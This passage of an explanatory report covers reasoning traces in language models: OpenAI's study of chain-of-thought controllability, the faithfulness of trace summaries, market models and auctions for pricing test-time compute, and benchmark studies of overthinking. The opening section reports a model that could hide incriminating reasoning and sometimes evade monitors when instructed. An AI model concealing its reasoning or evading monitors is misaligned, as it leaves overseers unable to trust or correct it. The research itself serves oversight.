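A model might also hide its reasoning deliberately, if it has enough control over what it writes in the trace. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of this ability, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers took problems from established benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words relevant to the problem.

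The score for each model was the share of its traces that followed the instruction, whether or not the answer was right. Across 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks, no frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest scored 0.1%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. OpenAI acknowledged that following a formatting instruction is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, and that the test might overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide one.

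The reassuring result did not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Forkast reports a controllability score of 60.9% for Astra, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic found only a slight rise in controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1, and that Google found none in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the trace. They also point out that a model able to control its trace may not use that ability to hide anything.

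### Comparing traces with their summaries

There is far less evidence on whether summaries match their traces, because an outsider needs the hidden trace to compare them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* makes the one direct comparison available, using traces extracted for the study. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about formatting the answer, and left out all the mathematics. In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus, the model stated the answer before deriving it. If a summary presents such a trace as an ordinary derivation, a reader will misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

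The researchers suspected that a weaker model was summarising a stronger one's work. They used a language model to flag suspicious cases, then inspected those, so the examples show that bad summaries occur but not how often.

The missing figure matters because omissions from the trace and from the summary compound:

chance that the buyer learns of an influence = chance that the trace mentions it × chance that the summary keeps it

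Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases. If a summariser kept four out of five of those mentions, the buyer would learn of the hint in 20% of cases. The four-out-of-five figure is invented, and no published study has measured the real one for current commercial summaries.

### The case for summaries

Even so, many readers are better off with a summary, because traces are long and newer ones can be hard to follow even when they are short. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on a misbehaving agent. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled without them.

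Safety and privacy are further reasons to show a summary instead of the full trace. A model may write dangerous information in its trace and then leave it out of the answer. It may also repeat confidential instructions or personal details from a document. If a company builds a customer service tool on Claude or Gemini and displays the model's thinking, its customers could read this material. The provider can remove it from a summary without changing the trace.

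Privacy is a weak reason to refuse a developer the full trace, since the developer often supplied the private material. Misuse and distillation would still be risks.

Davies and Bearman propose giving raw traces to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, under agreed terms. AI developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment of risks from their internal models. An auditor with similar access could check the token count behind a bill without the provider publishing the text, but would still need to know that the provider had handed over the trace the model generated.

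## A market model in which providers gain from longer reasoning

An auditor could verify every token on a bill without learning whether the buyer needed that many. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows how competing providers can end up selling reasoning that costs more than it is worth, even when they count tokens honestly and buyers know how good the answers are.

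Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering, rather than during training. Producing a longer reasoning trace uses more of it, as does generating several answers to the same question and choosing one. The buyer pays for all the tokens in both cases.

### How the model works

Several providers compete for a task, such as diagnosing patients from their medical records. Each provider picks a level of compute for that task from a fixed list, and is free to pick a different level for other tasks. Four quantities then matter for each request, all of them averages in dollars. Quality is what the answer is worth to the buyer. Price is what the buyer pays, which grows with the number of tokens. Cost is what the provider spends on generating the answer. Buyer value is what the buyer has left after paying:

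buyer value = quality − price

provider's profit = market share × (price − cost)

total welfare = quality − cost

Total welfare is the buyer's value plus the provider's profit. The price cancels out of this sum because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the provider.

Market share depends on how buyers choose. In the simpler version, every buyer goes to the provider offering the highest value, and that provider serves all the requests. In the other, buyers make mistakes, and the share of a provider *i* offering value *V*ᵢ is

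share of *i* = exp(β*V*ᵢ) ÷ [exp(β*V*₀) + the sum of exp(β*V*ⱼ) over all providers *j*]

where *V*₀ is the value of using no provider at all. The larger β is, the more reliably buyers pick the best offer.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that price minus cost rises with every increase in compute. Artola Velasco and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a provider is unlikely to sell tokens for less than they cost. Because the argument relies on the margin on metered tokens, the result does not apply to flat-fee subscriptions.

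### The example with two providers

Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the buyer, and both providers charge 25% more than their costs. Each can run its model at low or high compute:

| | Accuracy | Quality | Cost | Price | Buyer value | Profit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
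| Provider 2, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

Provider 2 can offer the buyer at most $0.375. Provider 1 beats that at either compute level and so wins the buyer. It chooses high compute because it earns $0.25 there, four times the $0.0625 it would earn at low compute.

The buyer pays $0.9375 more for an improvement worth $0.40, and so loses $0.5375. Provider 1 spends $0.75 of the extra payment on additional computation and gains the remaining $0.1875. Total welfare therefore falls by $0.35, from $1.15 to $0.80.

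High compute raises accuracy from 70% to 90% here, so this isn't overthinking as measured by accuracy. It is closer to selling the buyer more accuracy than they need, though that also depends on how much they value it. If a percentage point of accuracy were worth more than 3.75 cents, high compute would be better for total welfare. Above about 4.7 cents, the buyer would prefer it too, even at provider 1's prices.

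### Where the market settles

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that such a market always has an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no provider can gain by changing only its own level. If providers adjust one at a time, and only in ways that raise their own profit, they reach an equilibrium after a finite number of steps. The proof constructs a score for the whole market that rises with every such change. There are only finitely many combinations of levels, so the score cannot rise forever.

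If buyers always take the best offer, then in equilibrium the provider able to offer the highest value serves everyone. It raises its compute as far as it can while still offering buyers more value than its strongest rival's best possible offer. The same holds if buyers make small enough mistakes.

Competition therefore protects the buyer only up to the value of the second-best offer. If provider 2's offer were worth $0.60 to the buyer, provider 1 would lose the buyer by using high compute, so it would have to return to low compute. The buyer would then be about 54 cents better off, even without using provider 2.

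Provider 1 could make more money by raising its price instead. At low compute it could charge almost $1.025 and still beat provider 2's offer, for a profit of about $0.775. It can't do so in the model because the markup is fixed. Real providers can change their prices, but a list price applies to every customer and task, and buyers compare list prices. Lengthening the reasoning on one kind of task raises the price of that task alone, without changing the list price.

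This incentive does not depend on hiding the reasoning. The buyer in the example knows that provider 1 is 90% accurate and charges $1.25, and accepts because provider 2 is worse. Reading the trace might show that most of the reasoning added little, but provider 1 would still earn more by supplying it, and the buyer would still have no better offer. The buyer would gain from being able to choose low compute, which is a different remedy from disclosure.

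### The simulated markets

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated two markets with openly released models to see how large the loss might be. In the first, nine providers each served a small Llama or Qwen model without a reasoning mode. These providers used extra compute by generating up to 64 answers and picking either the most common one or the one a separate scoring model rated highest. In the second, three providers served small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

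The tasks came from four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (hard science questions) and, for the models without reasoning, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The researchers measured accuracy and token counts, took prices from a public list of model hosts, and assumed every provider charged 25% above cost.

The paper measures the loss by the price of anarchy, which is the highest welfare the providers' compute choices could produce divided by the welfare at equilibrium. In the two-provider example, it is $1.15 ÷ $0.80, or about 1.44. On GSM8K, it was 1.19 for the market of nine models without reasoning. The paper's headline figure of "up to 19%" comes from this ratio, though the market lost 16% of the available welfare. For the reasoning models, the inefficiency was only about 0.6%.

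Only the smaller figure applies to reasoning tokens, and it is too small to support much alarm, though it may be an underestimate. The researchers could not set the effort level of these models, so they generated 32 outputs per question and sorted them into five groups by length. Traces that happen to run long are an imperfect substitute for a high effort setting, and commercial providers may be able to choose from a wider range of lengths.

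The 16% seems to describe buyers for whom a correct answer is worth less than a cent. According to the paper, a percentage point of accuracy on GSM8K was worth $0.008, which would make a correct answer worth 80 cents. But the buyer value and price in its results never add up to more than $0.0076 per request, which fits a correct answer worth $0.008, a hundredth of the stated value. At 80 cents, even one more point of accuracy would be worth several times the average price of about a tenth of a cent, and much of the supposed waste would be worth paying for. The researchers do report similar patterns across a range of valuations.

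The simulations combined measured accuracy data with assumed behaviour. They show what profit-seeking providers would do under these assumptions, but provide no evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sets its models' reasoning this way.

### A reverse second-price auction

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing payment by the token with an auction. The buyer gives a third-party platform a small set of queries typical of the task. Each provider picks a compute level, estimates its quality on those queries, and bids that quality together with a price. The platform awards the task to the provider offering the highest value, and sets the payment by this rule:

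payment = winner's quality − value offered by the runner-up

The winning provider's own price affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to bid above its cost. Its profit is its quality minus its cost minus the runner-up's value. Because it cannot influence the runner-up's value, it earns most at the compute level that maximises quality minus cost, which is also the level that maximises welfare.

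The researchers do not run the auction on their own example, but the rule is easy to apply. Provider 2's best bid is low compute at its cost of $0.50, which offers the buyer a net value of $0.50. Provider 1 bids low compute at $0.25, offering $1.15, and wins. The buyer pays $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, so provider 1 earns a profit of $0.65. With high compute, provider 1 would receive $1.30 and spend $1.00, for a profit of $0.30.

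| | Buyer pays | Buyer value | Provider 1's profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, if provider 1 chose low | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Market at equilibrium (high) | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Auction (low) | $0.90 | $0.50 | $0.65 | $1.15 |

The auction recovers the lost 35 cents, but provider 1 takes all of it, plus another five cents from the buyer. This result is disappointing for the buyer, but it arises partly because the model has only two compute levels. If provider 1 could adjust its reasoning finely, it would keep lengthening it until the buyer was left with barely more than the $0.375 that provider 2 offers at its ordinary prices. The auction's $0.50 would be an improvement on that.

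In the simulations with models that don't reason, the auction raised buyers' value by 29% and cut providers' profit by 28%. The market had settled at 16 generated answers per question, while the auction's winner generated two. With reasoning models, the auction raised buyers' value by 2.8% and tripled providers' profit. The compute level for these models was the same in the market and the auction, so the improvement came from sending every request to the best provider instead of spreading requests among three.

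A provider might win the auction by exaggerating its quality. In an extended version, the platform checks a sample of the winner's answers and uses the measured quality to calculate the payment. A provider that overstated its quality to beat a better rival would then lose money on average. Such checks work for code that either passes its tests or fails them, but they are much harder for a legal memo or a marketing plan, where buyers may not agree on what a good answer is. Providers could also collude over their bids, a known weakness of second-price auctions.

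### Full machines

The model assumes that a provider can always serve another request. When its machines are full, however, a long answer displaces shorter ones. If cost is a fair measure of machine time, provider 1 can serve four low-compute requests with the capacity needed for one high-compute request. The four requests earn it 4 × $0.0625 = $0.25, the same as the one high-compute request, so it no longer has an incentive to lengthen the reasoning. They also produce $4.60 of welfare, compared with $0.80 from the high-compute request.

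Capacity was short for at least part of 2026. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic lowered a default setting for how its model thinks and, some weeks later, made subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours. In November the analyst Nick Patience reported a survey in which usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Gemini.

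So in 2026, some providers may have had little to gain from longer reasoning even on metered plans. Anthropic's measures with subscribers are weaker evidence of this, because a flat fee already gives a provider reason to economise. The restraint would also last only as long as the compute shortage, because a provider with idle machines would again gain from longer reasoning, as in the model.

### Buyers who can choose, leave or misjudge

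In the model, the provider alone sets the compute level. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI built to adjust how deeply it reasons for each request. But the large providers also offer effort settings, and a buyer who could order low compute from provider 1 would do so and keep $1.0875. Effort settings are the most direct solution to the problem in the example, but they are incomplete because the provider decides how much reasoning "low" means and picks the default for buyers who set nothing.

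The model covers a single round, so it leaves out the customers a provider may later lose by wasting their money. High compute quadruples provider 1's profit per request, so it is more profitable than low compute as long as provider 1 keeps more than a quarter of the requests it would have served at low compute.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines how buyers respond to price, using data from Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Its preliminary estimate of the price elasticity was just above one, meaning that a 1% higher price reduced usage by slightly more than 1%. If this held for a fourfold increase in the price of a request, provider 1 would keep slightly less than a quarter of its requests. It would earn slightly less than before, not counting any customers attracted by the better answers. Padding the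 reasoning without improving the answers would therefore be unprofitable.

That calculation is rough because it relies on day-to-day changes in the price per token. A buyer can look up that price, but a longer trace shows up only in the bill.

Other findings suggest that buyers are slow to leave. Most firms in the data put nearly all their usage on one model, even when they had tried several. Openly released models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but handled under 30% of the tokens. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that when a company releases a new model, demand for it rarely comes from users of other companies' models. A provider with loyal customers can lengthen reasoning further than the equilibrium allows, because those customers stay even when a rival offers more. But Demirer and colleagues found that the leading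 model usually kept its place for only a few months, so no provider can count on that loyalty for long.

Buyers also have to know what quality they are getting. In the example, accuracy differs by 20 points between the two levels, which a buyer could detect reliably with about 60 test requests at each level. Telling 90% from 91% would take about 13,500 at each. A careful buyer will therefore notice a large difference in quality, but few will ever establish that the last doubling of a reasoning trace gained them only half a point. If extra reasoning adds as little as some tests suggest, waste is most likely in that last part of the trace.

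### Paying for results

A buyer could instead pay for correct answers and let the provider decide how much to reason, so that the provider bears the cost of longer reasoning. Suppose the buyer in the example pays $0.50 to provider 1 for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. At low compute, provider 1 receives $0.35 on average and makes $0.10. At high compute, it receives $0.45 and loses $0.55. It therefore chooses low compute, and the buyer keeps $1.05, almost as much as with metered low compute.

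Charging by a different unit of length would not remove a provider's incentive to lengthen its reasoning. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging by the character so that providers gain nothing by misreporting how they split a text into tokens, but a longer trace would still cost the buyer more.

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, designed payment for results against the opposite danger, a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model than the buyer wants. Such a provider has to earn enough extra from good answers to cover the cost of the better model. With answers that only pass or fail, this requires

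payment per pass ≥ difference in cost ÷ difference in pass rate

For provider 1's two levels, the formula gives $0.75 ÷ 0.20 = $3.75. A buyer with high stakes who wants the 90% service must pay at least that much per correct answer, or provider 1 will quietly supply the 70% service. The minimum payment rises as the gain in accuracy shrinks, so if high compute reached only 75%, it would be $15.

Saig and colleagues found the same pattern with three sizes of an openly released coding model. The contract for a set of beginners' programming problems cost more than the one for a harder set, because the largest model's lead over the smaller ones was narrower on the easy problems. A buyer usually doesn't know the provider's costs but can set the payment from an upper limit on them, which raised the payment by about 15% in both tests. For conversation, where another model graded each answer from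 1 to 10, two of the three contract designs paid nothing for the worst answers, a standard amount for most, and a bonus for the best.

Such contracts need a grader that both sides accept. The researchers also acknowledge that the benchmarks used to set the payments cover a much narrower range of questions than real customers ask.

### Settling for the second-best service

*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which providers can be dishonest. A provider may swap in a cheaper model, report more tokens than it generated, or do both. The buyer sees only the answers and the bills, but it has many requests and can protect itself by distributing them according to how providers behave.

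The buyer announces a procedure with four phases. In the first, it tries every provider on a batch of requests. In the second, it tells the best performer what value the runner-up delivered, and sends the best performer most of the remaining requests as long as its average stays close to or above that value. In the last two phases, the buyer rewards each provider with a limited number of unchecked requests, for which the provider can use its worst model and charge for the maximum length. The number depends on the provider's results in the trial, so behaving honestly in the trial is its most profitable option.

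The procedure deliberately lets providers cheat at the end, but these requests make up a smaller share of the total as the total grows. The buyer gets nearly the value an honest runner-up would have delivered. Cao and colleagues also prove that no procedure of this kind can guarantee substantially more. Only the best provider knows how far ahead it is, and rewarding it enough to pass part of that advantage on to the buyer would take more requests than the buyer has.

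A simulation covered a million requests to solve network-flow problems, with three providers that could each choose among three models. The strongest provider could use GPT-5 at high or medium effort, or DeepSeek-R1. It earned the most by following the strategy the procedure intends, which left the buyer with about 611,000 units of value. An honest provider would have left the buyer with about 808,000. The procedure therefore limits over-reporting but does not prevent it, because the strongest provider still inflates its bills up to the point where the buyer would do as well with the runner-up.

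The guarantee also fails if the two best providers recognise each other and collude. It requires providers to know in advance how well their models perform, and it requires the buyer's benefit to grow by more than the total cost when a provider spends more per token. A move like provider 1's from low to high compute would not meet this last condition, because it adds $0.40 of quality for $0.75 of cost.

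## Overthinking in measured tests

Longer reasoning often doesn't improve the answer, unlike in the market model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an openly released reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. It reached the answer after 39 tokens, then solved the problem another 12 times, with methods that included counting objects, subtraction and binary. It used 901 tokens in all.

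To measure the waste, the researchers compared the point at which a model first reached the correct answer with the full length of its output:

outcome efficiency = tokens up to the first correct answer ÷ total tokens

For 2 + 3, the ratio is 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. They averaged this ratio over all questions, counting a question the model never solved as zero. On three sets of school mathematics problems, QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 scored between 42% and 52%, so about half of their output came after they had a correct answer. When the models solved a problem, their first solution was right more than 92% of the time. Both models also produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones.

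This measure counts every check as waste, which is a little harsh. Only someone who already knows the answer can tell that the first solution was right, and a model that always stopped there would miss the cases where a later attempt corrects an early mistake. A comparison with a conventional model is fairer. On the easiest problems, R1 scored 97.1% using an average of 845 tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which doesn't reason at length, scored 96.3% with 213. On competition problems, R1 scored 96.4% with 2,704 tokens and the Qwen model scored 86.8% with 593. The extra reasoning added little on the easiest problems but almost ten points on the competition problems.

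Some of QwQ's output was avoidable even on the harder competition problems. Chen and colleagues trained the model on shorter versions of its own answers, which cut its output on those problems by 48.6% without lowering its accuracy.

### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

Answers with longer reasoning traces are usually less accurate, but this is weak evidence of overthinking because hard questions cause both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy question and gets 95% right, and uses 10,000 on each hard question and gets 40% right. The long traces would look harmful even if the model would have got only 20% of the hard questions right with 1,000 tokens.

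Accuracy can fall sharply as outputs get longer. In the puzzles of *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, while the average output of the models tested rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. *Medmarks* (2026) shows that this correlation can be misleading. OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss models spent more tokens on the medical questions they got wrong, yet they scored better when the researchers raised their effort setting. Shortening their reasoning because of the first result would have made the models worse.

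*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) controls for question difficulty in two ways. In one experiment, each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by reasoning length and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the long traces. In the other, the researchers told the model beforehand how much to reason, using a token budget and words such as "think harder" or, for OpenAI's models, the effort setting.

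Both methods have flaws. A run that goes wrong early may grow long because the model is struggling, in which case the error causes the extra length. Setting the length beforehand avoids that problem, but an instruction to think harder may also change how the model interprets the question. The models also followed their budgets only loosely.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning trace off after every line, made the model answer immediately, and recorded when the answer first became correct and whether it was still correct at the end of the trace.

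### When longer reasoning spoils the answer

Gema and colleagues wrote questions designed to distract a model. One kind mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. Accuracy fell with both methods.

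When the researchers ranked R1's repeated answers by length, with five irrelevant statements included, R1 scored 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. But when they set the length themselves, its accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that its longest traces were long partly because it had already gone wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with both methods.

A second task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With little reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, which predict grades well. When it reasoned more, it gave extra weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

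Longer reasoning did no such harm on standard arithmetic tests, so these results show that the harm is possible, not that it is typical. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the ranking experiment on existing benchmarks. Longer answers did worse on two benchmarks and better on two others when the prompts contained no distracting material, but they did worse on every benchmark when misleading passages were added. A buyer whose software fills prompts with search results therefore has more reason to worry than one who sends short, clean questions.

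Caldarella and colleagues distinguish verbose overthinking, in which the model wastes tokens but keeps its correct answer, from harmful overthinking, in which it ends up with a wrong one. They worked mainly with open models that reason about images. Stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. Ordinary early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

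In practice, nobody could stop a model at exactly that point, because finding it requires the answer key. Some of the ten points could also be luck, since a model that switches between two answers will at some point reach the right one even without good grounds for it. The researchers reply that luck should matter most in multiple-choice questions, where they found harmful overthinking less often (11% of cases, compared with 24% for open-ended questions). That weakens the objection but doesn't rule out luck.

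*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) used a similar technique on six open models. On average, each model did between 41% and 74% of its reasoning after its accuracy had peaked, and finished 5.6 to 13.4 points below that peak. The cases with the most surplus reasoning did not necessarily lose the most accuracy.

Researchers need the reasoning trace to count the solutions in it or cut it short, so outside researchers can't use these techniques when a provider hides the trace. They can still use the provider's token counts to compare repeated answers or effort settings.

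### Agents that plan instead of checking

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. It uses "overthinking" in a different sense, to mean that an agent relies on its own predictions instead of, for example, running the code and reading the result. The researchers gave 19 models real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored about 3,900 runs for this tendency on a scale of 0 to 10, without being told which runs had succeeded. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

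More tokens did not mean more overthinking in this sense. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so the shorter reasoning was slightly worse. (Cuadron and colleagues describe the gap as 35%, but these two averages differ by only about 14%.) High effort also solved more problems, though at a much higher price:

| o1 configuration | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
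| Low effort, better of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, best of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| High effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The "best" run is the one with the lowest overthinking score, so the researchers could choose it without knowing which run had worked. Three cheap attempts did about as well as one expensive attempt and together cost $200 less. Giving o1 built-in tool calling helped far more, raising its success rate at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7%, though the researchers note that this helped much less on another benchmark.

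The newer GPT-5.5 has a similar weakness. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the model answered questions about data without opening the data on 89% of one benchmark's tasks. High effort reduced this to 78%, with no clear change in accuracy. At high effort, the model was right 49% of the time when it used a tool and 20% when it did not, so longer reasoning did not make up for failing to check the data.

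### Thinking too little

A model can also stop too soon, and most ways of curing one fault make the other worse. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on 1,460 easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod, and 610 hard problems. Some of the models can answer with or without thinking:

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Easy questions: without / with thinking | Hard problems: without / with thinking |
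|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | – / 97.1% | – / 57.9% |
| o3 | 235 | – / 97.5% | – / 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 97.4% / 99.3% | 32.1% / 58.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 96.9% / 98.3% | 18.9% / 55.5% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | – / 95.7% | – / 42.9% |

The contrast between easy and hard questions comes partly from how the researchers chose them. They kept a general-knowledge question only if a non-reasoning model gave the expected answer eight times out of eight, and a type of hard problem only if a small reasoning model beat a much larger non-reasoning one by more than ten points. The differences between reasoning models are more informative, because all of them were tested on the same questions. On the easy questions, Magistral Small used about 21 times as many thinking tokens as GPT-OSS-120B and got slightly fewer right.

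A model can also produce a long trace while thinking too little about each approach. According to *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), R1 and QwQ often dropped a promising approach to a hard mathematics problem and started another, and they did this more often when their final answer was wrong. Exploring many ideas makes such a trace expensive, but the model fails because it doesn't finish any of them.

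Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a method for shortening its reasoning. Five of them lowered accuracy on the hard problems, one by 13 points. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink worked better. This reduced their thinking on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy, and lowered accuracy on the hard problems by about one point. A provider that shortens reasoning more aggressively than this may save its customers money on easy requests but give them less accurate answers to hard ones.

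### Frontier models in 2026

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Researchers testing newer commercial models have mainly compared effort settings, and have found that extra reasoning often gains little but rarely does harm.

*Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents on 180 spatial tasks, gives the most detailed costs. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of the tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, while the estimated cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. Each step up cost more than the last:

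| Change in effort | Extra output tokens per task | Gain in success rate | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 28,300 | 4.4 points | 6,400 |
| Medium to high | 43,300 | 5.1 points | 8,500 |
| High to maximum | 105,100 | 6.1 points | 17,200 |

Over the whole range of effort, the buyer pays about $56 for each additional task completed, compared with about $30 per completed task at low effort. Whether that is worth paying depends on the task. The extra reasoning still led to more completed tasks, so on average it isn't overthinking.

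The newest models can gain a lot from reasoning. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests the scientific judgement of agents that run experiments, varied reasoning effort on 66 tasks under a plan registered in advance. Scores for the Claude 5.5 models rose steeply with more reasoning, but this used a lot of tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but scored low.

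Models gain least from extra reasoning on tasks they can already do. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked models to choose the right dictionary meaning of a word in context. GPT-5.5 improved from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at the highest setting, and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. Often a small amount of reasoning produces nearly all the improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) without reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium.

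More reasoning effort does not always improve results on hard tasks. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer while other agents get in their way. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 53 tasks it had failed at low effort and failed 11 it had solved, a clear improvement. Claude Opus 5 gained 33 and lost 23, a difference that could easily be chance, even though it passed only about a quarter of the tasks and had plenty of room to improve. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort and its score fell by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval for the change from −3.0 to +0.7.

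A buyer who habitually pays for high effort is therefore likely to waste money on some tasks, and has to test to find out which. The small drops in Grok's and Terra's scores are not evidence of real harm. However, none of these tests used Gema and colleagues' trick questions, so those may still mislead current models.

### Why training produces long traces

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so an extra check that corrects one answer in a hundred increases the reward in training, no matter how many tokens it uses.

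Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found a less obvious cause in Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

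Training makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also divides by length, so that

push on each token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

Suppose the model gives two right answers, each earning a reward of 1, and two wrong ones, each earning 0. The right answers then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training divides each advantage by the answer's length, so it pushes down each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer by 0.001, but each token of a 10,000-token one by only 0.0001. Because training discourages long wrong answers less per token, the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. For right answers, the same division favours short ones.

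To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version that leaves out both divisions. In both versions, answers grew longer at first while the reward was rising. With GRPO, they kept growing even when the reward was barely improving. The correction prevented this later growth and made wrong answers much shorter. The bias therefore explains only part of the growth.

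They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives separate evidence that training on wrong answers as well as right ones lengthens a model's output. By late 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, described the bias as a known problem with a one-line fix. These studies do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained a commercial model with this bias.

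Some of this habit appears before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model, the starting point for R1-Zero, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" while solving a problem about Pascal's triangle. It presumably learned to write this way from its training text.

Models are also bad at judging how much thought a question needs. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models used about 42 more thinking tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question, and reasoned longer when the answer was a number, even for simple factual questions. They suspect that heavy training on mathematics is responsible. Using a separate program to sort easy questions from hard ones did not solve the problem, since it reduced Qwen3's thinking on easy questions by less than half and lowered its score on the hard problems by about four points.

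Providers can make a model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its numbers with less precision, but this can lengthen its reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), severe quantisation of a small Qwen model increased its average output from 11,200 to 15,000 tokens while its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 37.8%. Discouraging certain words that prolong reasoning shortened the quantised model's output by about 23% without reducing its accuracy. The effect may be smaller in large commercial models, but a provider could unintentionally raise its customers' bills this way.

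### What providers have done to shorten reasoning

Providers now compete on using fewer tokens. On its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertised that the model was "trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries". OpenAI says in its developer documentation that Astra's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models in several evaluations, despite a higher price per token. It also quotes a customer that reports using up to 20% fewer tokens with Astra than with other models it had tested.

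According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new processor, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified while using 76% fewer output tokens.

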